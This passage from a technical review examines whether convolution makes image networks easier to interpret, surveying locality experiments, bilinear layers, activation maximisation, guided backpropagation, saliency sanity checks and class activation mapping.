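| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.1% | 55.7% | 95.9% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 63.6% | 35.5% | 91.0% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |

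On CIFAR-10, removing weight sharing lowered the deep network's accuracy by 3.7 points, and removing locality as well lowered it by a further 22.4. For the shallow network, the drops were 1.2 and 7.2 points. On SVHN, weight sharing made no difference to the deep network's accuracy and slightly lowered the shallow network's. Neyshabur concludes that most of the benefit of convolution comes from local connections. The fully connected networks also have many more weights than the locally connected ones, so the loss of locality may not explain the whole second drop. But training with β-LASSO raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy to 85.2%, close to that of its locally connected counterpart, which supports Neyshabur's conclusion.

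The comparison doesn't include a network with weight sharing but no locality. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, come closer to separating these two properties. They analyse a small convolutional "teacher" network that labels random inputs, and two "student" networks, one convolutional and one locally connected, that learn to reproduce those labels. Each input has P positions with D numbers at each, where D is very large.

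If the positions are uncorrelated, both students go through the same stages of learning, but the locally connected one needs P times as many examples, where P is the number of positions. This is because each example gives the shared filter a correction from every position, but gives a separate filter a correction only from its own.

Correlations between positions can reduce this advantage, because the errors of a shared filter at different positions then tend to go in the same direction and add up. Let c be the correlation between any two positions, η the size of the training steps, σ the amount of noise in the labels and T the size of the teacher's weights. After long training with small steps, the remaining errors are approximately

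```
separate filters   (ησ²/π) · P / √(1 + 2T)
shared filter      (ησ²/π) · [ P / √(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c / √((1 + T)² − T²c²) ]
```

For P = 6, T = 1 and c = 0.5, the factors after ησ²/π are 3.5 for separate filters and 11.2 for a shared one when both use the same step size. When Mori and Weber instead chose the best constant step size for each student, separate filters did better only in short training with strong correlations, and a shared filter did better in long training. Their model gives every pair of positions the same correlation, but in photographs the correlation falls with distance, so the exact figures don't apply to real images.

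Locality helped even when the weights were shared. A student whose filter was as wide as the teacher's needed a number of examples proportional to D. With a wider filter, the number grew as D log D, because the teacher's pattern could fit into the filter at several offsets and training stalled until the student converged to one of them.

Both of these studies measure how well or how fast networks learn, not how easily people can understand them. A locally connected network could be nearly as accurate as a convolutional one and still take much more work to interpret, because it has separate filters at each position.

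### Bilinear layers

Some fully connected layers are readable because of the form of their computation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU to one. Take a unit with two inputs whose sums are simply x₁ and x₂. Its value is x₁x₂, which can also be written as

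```
x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)²  −  ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²
```

The first pattern, (1, 1)/√2, raises the output when the inputs agree, and the second, (1, −1)/√2, lowers it when they differ. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the unit's table of interactions, with eigenvalues ½ and −½.

The same rewriting works for any output of a bilinear layer, however many units it has. If v_k are the eigenvectors for that output and λ_k their eigenvalues, then

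```
output = Σ_k λ_k · (v_k · x)²
```

This is exact and needs only the weights. There is no ReLU to make the result approximate, as there was when Voss and colleagues multiplied weights along the paths through InceptionV1.

Pearce and colleagues applied it to a network that read whole images of handwritten digits. The network had an initial layer of weighted sums, one bilinear layer and a final layer with a score for each digit. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. The next two detected the bottom part of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were less intuitive but generally matched signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where the stroke should be. Here is how one eigenvector of each kind would affect the score, with invented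 numbers:

| | Top stroke (λ = 2) | Upward curve (λ = −1.5) | Contribution to the score for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written 5 | match 0.5, adds 0.5 | match 0.1, subtracts 0.015 | 0.485 |
| A digit with a curve there | match 0.1, adds 0.02 | match 0.5, subtracts 0.375 | −0.355 |

Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were similar when Pearce and colleagues retrained the network from a new random start. On pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors worked as local edge detectors, for example for the gap between trouser legs. This is strong evidence that a fully connected network can have interpretable features that also determine its answers.

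Squaring makes the pictures a little harder to read, because an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. When the training images had no added noise, the eigenvectors emphasized stray pixels far from the digit. The method also becomes more complicated in deeper networks, because two bilinear layers in a row multiply four inputs together, and a single table of pairs no longer describes the result. A person can view these eigenvectors as pictures only because they map back to pixels, whose positions are known.

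### The harmonic-loss experiment

The paper by Baek and colleagues that says fully connected networks do not appear to be interpretable also proposes a way to make them more so. An ordinary final layer scores each class with a weighted sum. Harmonic loss instead treats a class's weights as a point and measures the distance d from the input to it. The probability of class i is

```
p_i = (1/d_iⁿ) / Σ_j (1/d_jⁿ)
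```

where n controls how sharply the probability falls with distance. If there are two classes at distances 1 and 2, and n is 2, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Training moves each class's point towards the inputs that belong to the class, so the weights come to represent a typical example of it.

Baek and colleagues compared harmonic loss with the usual loss in a single-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has 784 weights for each of the 10 digits, one per pixel, so each digit's weights form a 28-by-28 picture. With harmonic loss, that picture resembles the digit. These weights are easy to interpret, but the network has no hidden units and therefore no intermediate features. In a deeper network, the final layer's weights would correspond to a typical example of each digit in terms of hidden units instead of pixels, and a person would first have to find out what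 those units represent. Both versions were fully connected, so the experiment tests the choice of loss and not the effect of convolution.

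## Pictures of what a unit responds to, and controls with random weights

Researchers can draw a unit's weights as a picture only if the unit's inputs have positions. In a fully connected network, this is true only in the first layer. For a unit at any depth and in any type of layer, researchers can instead search for the input image that activates it most.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this search and called it activation maximisation. If h(x) is the sum that a unit computes when the network receives the image x, they look for

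```
x* = argmax h(x)   among all images with ‖x‖ = ρ
```

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, the search could often raise the response without bound just by increasing the contrast.

For a unit in the first layer, h(x) is w·x plus the bias. Among images of the same norm, this is largest when the image is proportional to the weights:

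```
x* = ρ · w / ‖w‖
```

The picture is therefore the filter itself, possibly at a different contrast. For example, the two-by-two edge filter from the beginning has a norm of 2. If ρ is also 2, the best patch equals the filter, and the response is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Deeper units have no such formula, so the search proceeds in small steps:

1. Start with an image of random pixels.
2. Run the network on it, and use backpropagation to calculate how h would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
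3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises h, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm is ρ again.
5. Return to step 2 until h has almost stopped rising.

The search finds a local maximum, which may not be the unit's strongest possible response. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting images for each unit and kept the image that the unit responded to most strongly.

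### Readable units without convolution

In this first study, Erhan and colleagues used two kinds of densely connected network, a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders. Both learn one layer at a time without labels. They trained the networks on either 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels cut from natural images.

The paper describes the pictures for third-layer units as "interpretable and quite complex". In the networks trained on digits, some of these pictures looked like rough digits. In the autoencoders trained on patches, some second- and third-layer units detected corners. An older method, which adds up first-layer filters according to a unit's weights, seemed to find only parts of these patterns.

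Most of the nine starts led to roughly the same image. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many separate peaks. They also showed each unit's best image to the other units in the layer. The unit an image was made for usually responded to it most strongly, so the images were specific to their units.

Erhan and colleagues' result is a counterexample to the claim that only convolution gives units people can name. It also shows that first-layer filters can be a poor guide to the rest of a network. The deep belief network's first-layer filters for image patches looked unpromising, yet its second layer contained clear stripes and Gabor-like patterns. But they judged the pictures by eye and did not count how many units were readable.

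The small inputs are a more serious limitation. A 12-by-12-pixel patch is barely larger than one of AlexNet's 11-by-11 first-layer filters, so cutting out the patches already provided much of the locality that convolution would have. When Erhan and colleagues used 20-by-20 patches, the search no longer converged on a single best image. They suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are simple, and they predicted that convolutional versions of these networks would make good pictures possible for large images.

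Their search used no information about which pixels were neighbours, so by the pixel-shuffling argument, training on shuffled images would have been just as likely to produce the same pictures in shuffled form. The shapes in these pictures therefore came from what the networks had learned from the training images, but this is no longer true of later methods.

### What researchers added to make photographs work

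Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on ImageNet. For each class c, they looked for the image I that maximises

```
S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²
```

where S_c is the network's raw score for the class and λ sets the penalty for large pixel values. They avoided maximising the class's probability because the search can raise it by suppressing the other classes. With two classes that both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second score to −2 raises the first probability to 0.98, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class than before.

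Simonyan and colleagues considered the resulting images understandable, with several aspects of a class mixed in one picture. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, called them only slightly discernible. They explained that without further restrictions, the search tends to find extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns and copies of a motif with no overall structure.

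Part of the fine pattern probably comes from the design of convolutional networks. *Feature Visualization* (2017) observes that strided convolution and pooling create checkerboards in the gradient, the list of changes that backpropagation calculates. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. It covers pixels 2 and 4 twice, but pixels 1, 3 and 5 only once. The search therefore tends to change every second pixel more strongly, whatever the unit detects.

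Yosinski and colleagues suggest another possible cause. In four trained networks, the first-layer filters for the coarsest edges had an average response of 90 to photographs, while those for the finest edges averaged only 5.4. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of them. A small change in fine detail would then affect a unit more than an equally small change in coarse structure.

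Their remedy was to modify the image after every step of the search:

```
x ← r( x + η · ∂h/∂x )
```

The function r makes the image a little more like a photograph. Such assumptions about what images look like are known as image priors. Yosinski and colleagues combined up to four operations:

| Operation | What it suppresses |
|---|---|
| shrink all pixel values | a few extreme pixels that dominate the image |
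| blur the image | fine patterns |
| set pixels with small values to zero | faint clutter around the main object |
| set pixels that contribute little to the response to zero | clutter, judged by its effect on the unit |

A small example shows how strongly blurring can affect the result. Suppose a unit on a ring of four pixels has weights 4, −2, 4, −2, which are the sum of an even part, 1 1 1 1, and a striped part, 3 −3 3 −3. At equal norm, stripes excite the unit three times as strongly as an even grey, so plain activation maximisation gives a mostly striped picture. If the researcher averages each pixel with its right-hand neighbour after every step, the stripes cancel and the picture becomes 1 1 1 1.

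This picture may be more useful, because fine stripes are rare in photographs and may hardly ever appear in the unit's input. But it shows what activates the unit among smooth images, and the researcher chose to consider only those. Yosinski and colleagues also chose their settings by eye, looking through the results of 300 random combinations for four that complemented each other. They found that a person could guess the class from a set of pictures made with these settings in nearly every case, but they had selected many of the displayed pictures for being interpretable.

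*Feature Visualization* sorts the priors into three families. The first penalises fine detail directly. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third uses a separate model trained on photographs, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which parts come from the network being studied and which from the prior.

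All three use knowledge about images that the network may not have, such as which pixels are next to each other. A smooth shape in such a picture therefore does not prove that the network responds more strongly to smooth shapes, although it would in the pictures from 2009. Researchers could use the same priors on fully connected networks, and would need to for a fair comparison. Comparing Erhan and colleagues' pictures with those of InceptionV1 in *Feature Visualization* would mix the effect of convolution with the effects of eight years of improvements in priors and of different training images.

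### What the better pictures showed

Yosinski and colleagues compared convolutional and fully connected layers within one network, a close copy of AlexNet. They found channels in its fourth and fifth convolutional layers that responded to faces, text, flowers and fruit, although ImageNet has no class for faces or text. When they repeated the search for images that activate a unit from different random starts, the images varied more in higher layers, with a jump between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. They take this as a sign that the deeper units respond to more varied versions of the same thing.

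The jump resembles what Erhan and colleagues found with larger patches, where one picture no longer described a unit. But it may not be due to the kind of layer alone, because the fully connected units also come later in the network and receive input from the whole image, whereas each position in a convolutional channel depends on a limited region. Yosinski and colleagues found one practical advantage that does come from spatial layout. Their software could display the fifth layer as 256 maps of 13 by 13 positions, so a user moving in front of a camera could watch the response to a face move too. A plot of fully connected units could not show this movement.

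A single picture can mislead even when it is clear. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel in InceptionV1 for which the image that most strongly activates it shows eyes and downward curves, as if the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. The paper then optimized several images together, rewarding them for differing from each other. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel mainly detects fur. Photographs that activated the channel broadly supported this, and they included a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

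Synthesised pictures can also reveal responses that don't appear in the photographs that excite a unit most. One channel in Yosinski and colleagues' network responded most to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers. Its top nine photographs contained no flowers, while the synthesised pictures partly showed the response to them.

Readable pictures do not show that single channels are the right thing to study. *Feature Visualization* also searched for images that excited random combinations of channels. These images often seemed interpretable too, though less often than those for single channels.

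### Tracing a response back to the pixels

A second family of methods starts from a real photograph and works backwards from one response to the pixels that caused it. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which reverses each layer in turn. They ran a photograph through a network similar to AlexNet, chose one strong response and set all others in that layer to zero. They then repeated three operations until they reached the pixels:

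1. Undo the max-pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been. The network records these places, called switches, on the way up.
2. Set negative values to zero.
3. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

They displayed each channel's nine strongest responses in this way. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

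Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a deconvnet is almost the same as backpropagation. Both calculate how a signal at the top passes down to the pixels, and they differ only in how they handle ReLU. Springenberg and colleagues then combined the two rules in a method they called guided backpropagation. Here are all three rules for four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
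| Sum before ReLU, on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | −1 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Plain gradient: keep if the sum is positive | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet: keep if the signal is positive | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation: keep if both are positive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A map of the plain gradient, often called a saliency map, usually looks noisy. Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures, in which objects stand out against an empty background. Springenberg and colleagues found that it works in networks without max-pooling, where the deconvnet failed for higher layers because it had no switches.

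### The same pictures from untrained networks

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, noticed that these sharp pictures hardly depend on the class score they are supposed to explain. In a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet gave nearly the same picture of a cat whichever of the network's 1,000 class scores they started from, while the plain gradient's picture changed a great deal. To find out why, Nie and colleagues studied networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

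Their basic case is a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer of class scores, all with independent Gaussian weights of mean 0 and standard deviation c. They prove that if the number of filters N is large enough, then for any class k

```
guided backpropagation picture for class k  ≈  x
```

up to overall brightness, where x is the input image. The random network returns the photograph it was given.

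The proof works patch by patch. Let y be the patch of the image under the filters at one position, w_i the weights of filter i, and v_i the weight from that filter's response at this position to the class score. Guided backpropagation keeps filter i only if the filter responds to the patch and v_i is positive. It then adds up the filters it has kept:

```
Σ_i  ReLU(v_i) · [1 if w_i·y > 0, otherwise 0] · w_i
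     ≈  N · c/√(2π) · c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖
```

The first c/√(2π) is the average of ReLU(v_i). The second comes from the filters. A random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, but the filters that respond to y all point at least slightly in its direction. When many of them are added, their other components cancel and a copy of y remains. Each patch's copy is placed at the patch's original position in the image, and the overlapping copies add up to the photograph if the patches have similar norms.

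Two pixels are enough to see this. Suppose the patch is (3, 1) and the filters have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions:

```
four diagonal filters     the two that respond add up to    (1.4, 0)
eight filters             the four that respond add up to   (2.4, 1)
```

The second pixel disappears entirely with four filters. With eight, the ratio between the pixels is 2.4 to 1, already close to the correct 3 to 1.

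The same calculation explains why the other methods behave differently. The plain gradient uses v_i instead of ReLU(v_i), and the average of v_i is zero, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet ignores whether a filter responded, and the average of all the filters is also zero, so the copies cancel there too. Max-pooling largely prevents this, because it usually selects positions where the filter responded. As predicted, the deconvnet produced noise in a random network without max-pooling and a recognisable photograph in one with max-pooling.

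### Why small filters are enough

The recovery needs more filters when the filters are larger. Only the component of each filter along the patch contributes to the picture. In a filter with p weights, the other p − 1 components are noise that must average out. Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below ε requires a number of filters proportional to p/ε², apart from some smaller factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and about a thousand such filters are enough for an error of 0.1. A fully connected unit on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights, so by the same rule, reaching that error would take millions of units.

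Nie and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to networks with random weights, using a photograph of a tabby cat. The resulting picture showed the cat when the network had a convolutional layer of 256 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, but showed noise when it had a fully connected layer of 4,096 units. They then widened the fully connected layer to 70,000 units, shrinking its input to 64 by 64 pixels to limit the computation. The picture improved but was still worse than the one from a convolutional layer with only 64 filters.

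Comparing 70,000 fully connected units with 64 filters exaggerates the difference, because each filter produces a response at more than 100 by 100 positions. The convolutional layer therefore had over 700,000 hidden units, or about five for every number in its input image, while the fully connected layer had 5.7. The convolutional picture was still clearer despite these similar ratios, although the images also differed in size. Convolution also requires far fewer weights, with 9,408 in the 64 filters and 860 million in the fully connected layer.

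Neither network had been trained, so learning cannot explain the legible picture of the cat. Nie and colleagues attribute it to local connections together with the rule for ReLU. Their proof does not rely on weight sharing, because it averages over the filters at each position separately. A locally connected layer with random weights should therefore recover the photograph too.

Guided backpropagation gives a clear picture for a convolutional network and noise for a fully connected one even before training, so this difference does not necessarily mean that the convolutional network's features are easier to understand.

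Training does change the pictures. A VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every detail of the photograph, while a trained one left out much of the background. Nie and colleagues traced this to the trained convolutional layers, especially the early ones, which discard patches without edges or other learned patterns. Training the fully connected layers made almost no difference. The picture therefore depends on the learned filters, but very little on the class it is meant to explain. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient changed significantly, but the guided picture still showed the panda.

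These experiments concern class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus studied channels in the middle of a network. They also ran a check that doesn't depend on the deconvnet. When they covered the part of a photograph that appeared in a reconstruction, the channel's response dropped sharply. This supports the reconstruction's location of the feature, but the sharpness of the reconstruction is not evidence that the channel detects something simple. The objection doesn't apply to activation maximisation, which starts from noise and has no photograph to recover.

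### Randomising a trained network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the comparison with random weights into a general test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the layer that produces the class scores down to the first layer, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. Inception v3, a later version of InceptionV1, took 17 stages. A map that stays the same after all the weights have been replaced cannot be explaining what the network learned.

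| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changed |
| GradCAM | changed |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | the object's outline remained visible, but the signs soon bore no relation to the original |
| Guided backpropagation; guided GradCAM | stayed the same |

GradCAM weights the last convolutional feature maps by their effect on a class score and sums them, so it relies directly on the spatial layout that convolution keeps. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation picture. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and GradCAM pass the test and that guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail it. The methods in the third row are harder to judge because they multiply the gradient by the image or something close to it, so the object remains visible even if the gradient is random.

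In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a person could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation. In a medical example, the team used a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The guided backpropagation pictures from the trained network and from one with random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

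Their experiments included a fully connected network for handwritten digits, and they report that guided backpropagation was insensitive to the weights in every network they tested. This fits Nie and colleagues' estimate better than it may seem to, because a digit has only 784 pixels and the network's first layer had 2,500 units, which makes partial recovery plausible without local connections. As with Erhan and colleagues' patches, a small image can make a fully connected layer behave more like a convolutional one.

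Adebayo and colleagues explain the pictures from untrained networks by describing the architecture as a prior, an assumption about images built in before training. They cite work in which convolutional networks with random starting weights removed noise from a single image or filled in its missing parts, without any other training data. A method that ignores the learned weights may therefore still reveal something about the network's design, but it should be used only for questions about that design.

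They also show how a single convolutional filter can act as an edge detector, whatever its weights. Suppose a network applies one filter to an image, then ReLU, and adds up all the responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby responses are above zero. With the arbitrary filter (2, −1), a row with one step in brightness gives

```
input                    1   1   1   1   5   5   5   5
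response                 1   1   1  −3   5   5   5
gradient, inner pixels       1   1  −1   2   1   1
```

The gradient is the same in all flat areas and changes only at the step. A person would see an edge in this map, although nobody trained the filter to find one. The plain gradient still passes the randomisation test, because another random filter would give different values. Passing therefore shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that everything recognisable in it was learned.

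### Can synthesised pictures be trusted?

Activation maximisation starts without a photograph, but it has reliability problems of its own. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that someone with access to a network can make its pictures show anything at all. In InceptionV1, they took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images, and wired up a new unit A, in outline as follows:

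```
B = ReLU( D − k·E )
C = ReLU( F − k·(1 − E) )
A = B + C
```

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is zero and the search produces a picture of a donut. Altering every class unit in this way reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa.

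A second trick needed no classifier and relied on the fact that synthesised images usually excite units much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters to ResNet-50 that are inactive below that level. The pictures for all 512 units in one layer were then nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They synthesised a picture for each class and compared the responses it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the network, the pictures scored close to 0, which means the network processed a synthesised cat about as differently from a photographed cat as it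 would a photographed pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Synthesised pictures have unusual colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is to be expected. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that a good picture of a cat should excite the same detectors for parts of objects as a photograph does. They tested only the final class units, which a picture reaches after passing through the whole network, so their test doesn't show how well pictures describe units near the beginning, such as curve detectors. For those units, drawings, hand-sorted photographs and the weights were all consistent with the synthesised pictures.

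Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose a person knows the images that excite a unit most and least, and the unit's response to both. How well can the person predict its response to a new image? A guess halfway between the two responses is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general, or even for much simpler functions. Take two units that each read two pixels with values between 0 and 1:

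| | Image (0, 0) | Image (1, 1) | Image (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + 9x₂)/10 | 0, the minimum | 1, the maximum | 0.1 |
| (9x₁ + x₂)/10 | 0, the minimum | 1, the maximum | 0.9 |

The two units have the same best and worst images, yet they respond very differently to (1, 0).

This example depends on limiting each pixel separately. Under Erhan and colleagues' limit on the norm, the image that maximizes the response of a unit that computes a weighted sum is proportional to its weights, so the two units would have different pictures. Different deeper units can still have the same picture under that limit, because their responses can vary in many ways between the lowest and the highest.

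The theorem rules out guarantees, but it doesn't establish how well the pictures work for the units that training actually produces. Only tests with people can measure that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as photographs that excite the unit. *Feature Visualization* used such photographs to check the fur detector.

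To get guarantees, Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks whose structure restricts what a unit can compute. The bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues studied are an example. If the largest eigenvalue for an output is positive, the input of a given norm that maximizes the output is the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to that norm. Together, all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe exactly how the output depends on the input. Those layers were fully connected, whereas Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the failures in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, which are both convolutional.

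## Locating and labelling what units respond to

Activation maximisation works for any unit, convolutional or fully connected. Convolutional channels also have feature maps, which researchers use to find the part of an image that influenced a network's answer and to label channels automatically.

### Dividing a class score among positions

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end with global average pooling and a single layer of class scores. Let f_k(p,q) be the response of channel k at row p and column q of the last feature map, which has N positions, and let w_k be the channel's weight for some class. Leaving the bias aside, the class score is

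```
score = Σ_k w_k · (1/N) Σ_pq f_k(p,q)
      = (1/N) Σ_pq [ Σ_k w_k · f_k(p,q) ]
```

The second line only changes the order of addition, but its bracket gives each position's share of the score. Suppose the class "dog" has a weight of 2 for a fur channel and −½ for a grass channel:

```
fur map     grass map     contribution to "dog"
3  0        0  0           6   0
1  0        2  2           1  -1
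```

The four contributions average 1.5, which is the class score. They form a heat map of where the evidence for "dog" came from when enlarged to the size of the photograph. Brendel and Bethge's patch maps use the same arithmetic, but each position in their maps depends on a patch at most 33 pixels wide.

The derivation requires the score to be a weighted sum of responses that have positions, so it would also work if a network flattened its last maps and passed them straight to the class scores. It fails if a fully connected layer with ReLU comes in between, because the score is then no longer a sum of separate contributions from each position.

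Zhou, Khosla and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and a VGG network with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and class scores. They also modified GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). They trained the networks on ImageNet labels alone, without object locations. To locate an object, they kept the parts of the heat map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Each network had five guesses, and a guess counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right.

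The modified InceptionV1 had the lowest error, 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for a method that traces gradients through the original network back to the input pixels. On a separate test set, with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, its error was 37.1%. With full supervision, AlexNet had reached 34.2% and InceptionV1 26.7%.

The original InceptionV1 has a last map of 7 by 7 positions and a localisation error of 49.3%. Removing its later layers left a map of 14 by 14, and this higher resolution improved localisation, but the classification error for a single guess rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. Removing AlexNet's fully connected layers raised its classification error more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two convolutional layers reversed most of that increase.

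### GradCAM and the cost of averaging

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with fully connected layers after the last feature map. GradCAM replaces the weight w_k with the average gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if the channel's responses rose slightly:

```
α_k      = average over p,q of ∂score/∂f_k(p,q)
map(p,q) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · f_k(p,q) )
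```

In a network that CAM can handle, the gradient is the same at every position, so GradCAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, apart from the ReLU. GradCAM also works on other networks without retraining. With five guesses, its localisation error on an unmodified VGG-16 was 46.4%, compared with 45.1% for CAM on the modified version. With one guess, GradCAM's error was slightly lower, at 56.5% compared with 57.2%.

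Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM because, they argue, fully connected layers lose spatial information. Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions show that fully connected layers keep some of this information, but their units aren't arranged in a spatial grid, so Grad-CAM has to take its map from an earlier layer.

GradCAM's map is also no longer an exact account of the score. A fully connected layer can use the same channel differently in different places, but GradCAM gives the channel one weight everywhere. Here is a channel with two positions, of which the later layers ignore the lower one:

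| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient of the score | 2 | 0 |
| Response × gradient | 2 | 0 |
| GradCAM, with the average gradient of 1 | 1 | 3 |

GradCAM highlights the bottom most strongly, although it has no effect on the answer.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) produced this failure in a realistic network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a variant of VGG-16 whose first fully connected layer had weights of zero for the lowest 9 of the last map's 14 rows, so the lowest 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still had the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs. On test images with one animal above another of the same kind, the norm of GradCAM's map within the unseen strip was about 22% of the norm of the whole map. Six related methods also highlighted the strip.

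Only HiResCAM, which multiplies each response by its own gradient instead of an average gradient, left the strip blank. But its enlarged map was blank over the entire lowest 61% of the image, even though most of that area could affect the network's output. The network used five rows of the map, which cover only the top 39% of the image when enlarged, but pixels much lower down can affect the values in those rows.

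### What lies beneath a cell of a deep map

Enlarging a map relies on each cell describing the part of the image directly beneath it. Receptive fields in deep layers are much wider than that part, so this can hold only if the pixels beneath a cell have most of the influence on it.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested whether cells in a network's feature map depend on the image regions beneath them. They changed a photograph's pixels in small steps to push all the channels' responses in one cell of a 7 by 7 map towards zero, then looked at which pixels had changed most. In ResNet-101, some cells depended on a confined part of a bear, such as its head or an ear, while others depended on much of its body and the background. Among face recognition networks, the cells of a shallower one roughly matched the regions beneath them, but in two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the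 centre of the face.

Zhang and Günther conclude that the assumption fails for deeper networks. Their evidence is a few example images, so it doesn't show how often cells are misplaced or by how much. It is compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that influence is concentrated near the centre of the receptive field, because that finding is an average over many images.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) offers a partial remedy. It spreads each cell's value over the image in a bell-shaped pattern that follows the effective receptive field, instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells. This shows the uncertainty about position more accurately, but it uses the same pattern for every cell.

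*Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) removes the padding, so that every cell of the feature map corresponds exactly to one patch of the image. In its example, a network with a receptive field 200 pixels wide and a total stride of 8 turns a 224-pixel image into a 4 by 4 map. Each patch covers about 80% of the image, so a person who knows which pixels could have affected a cell still knows very little about which ones did.

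### Matching channels to labelled regions

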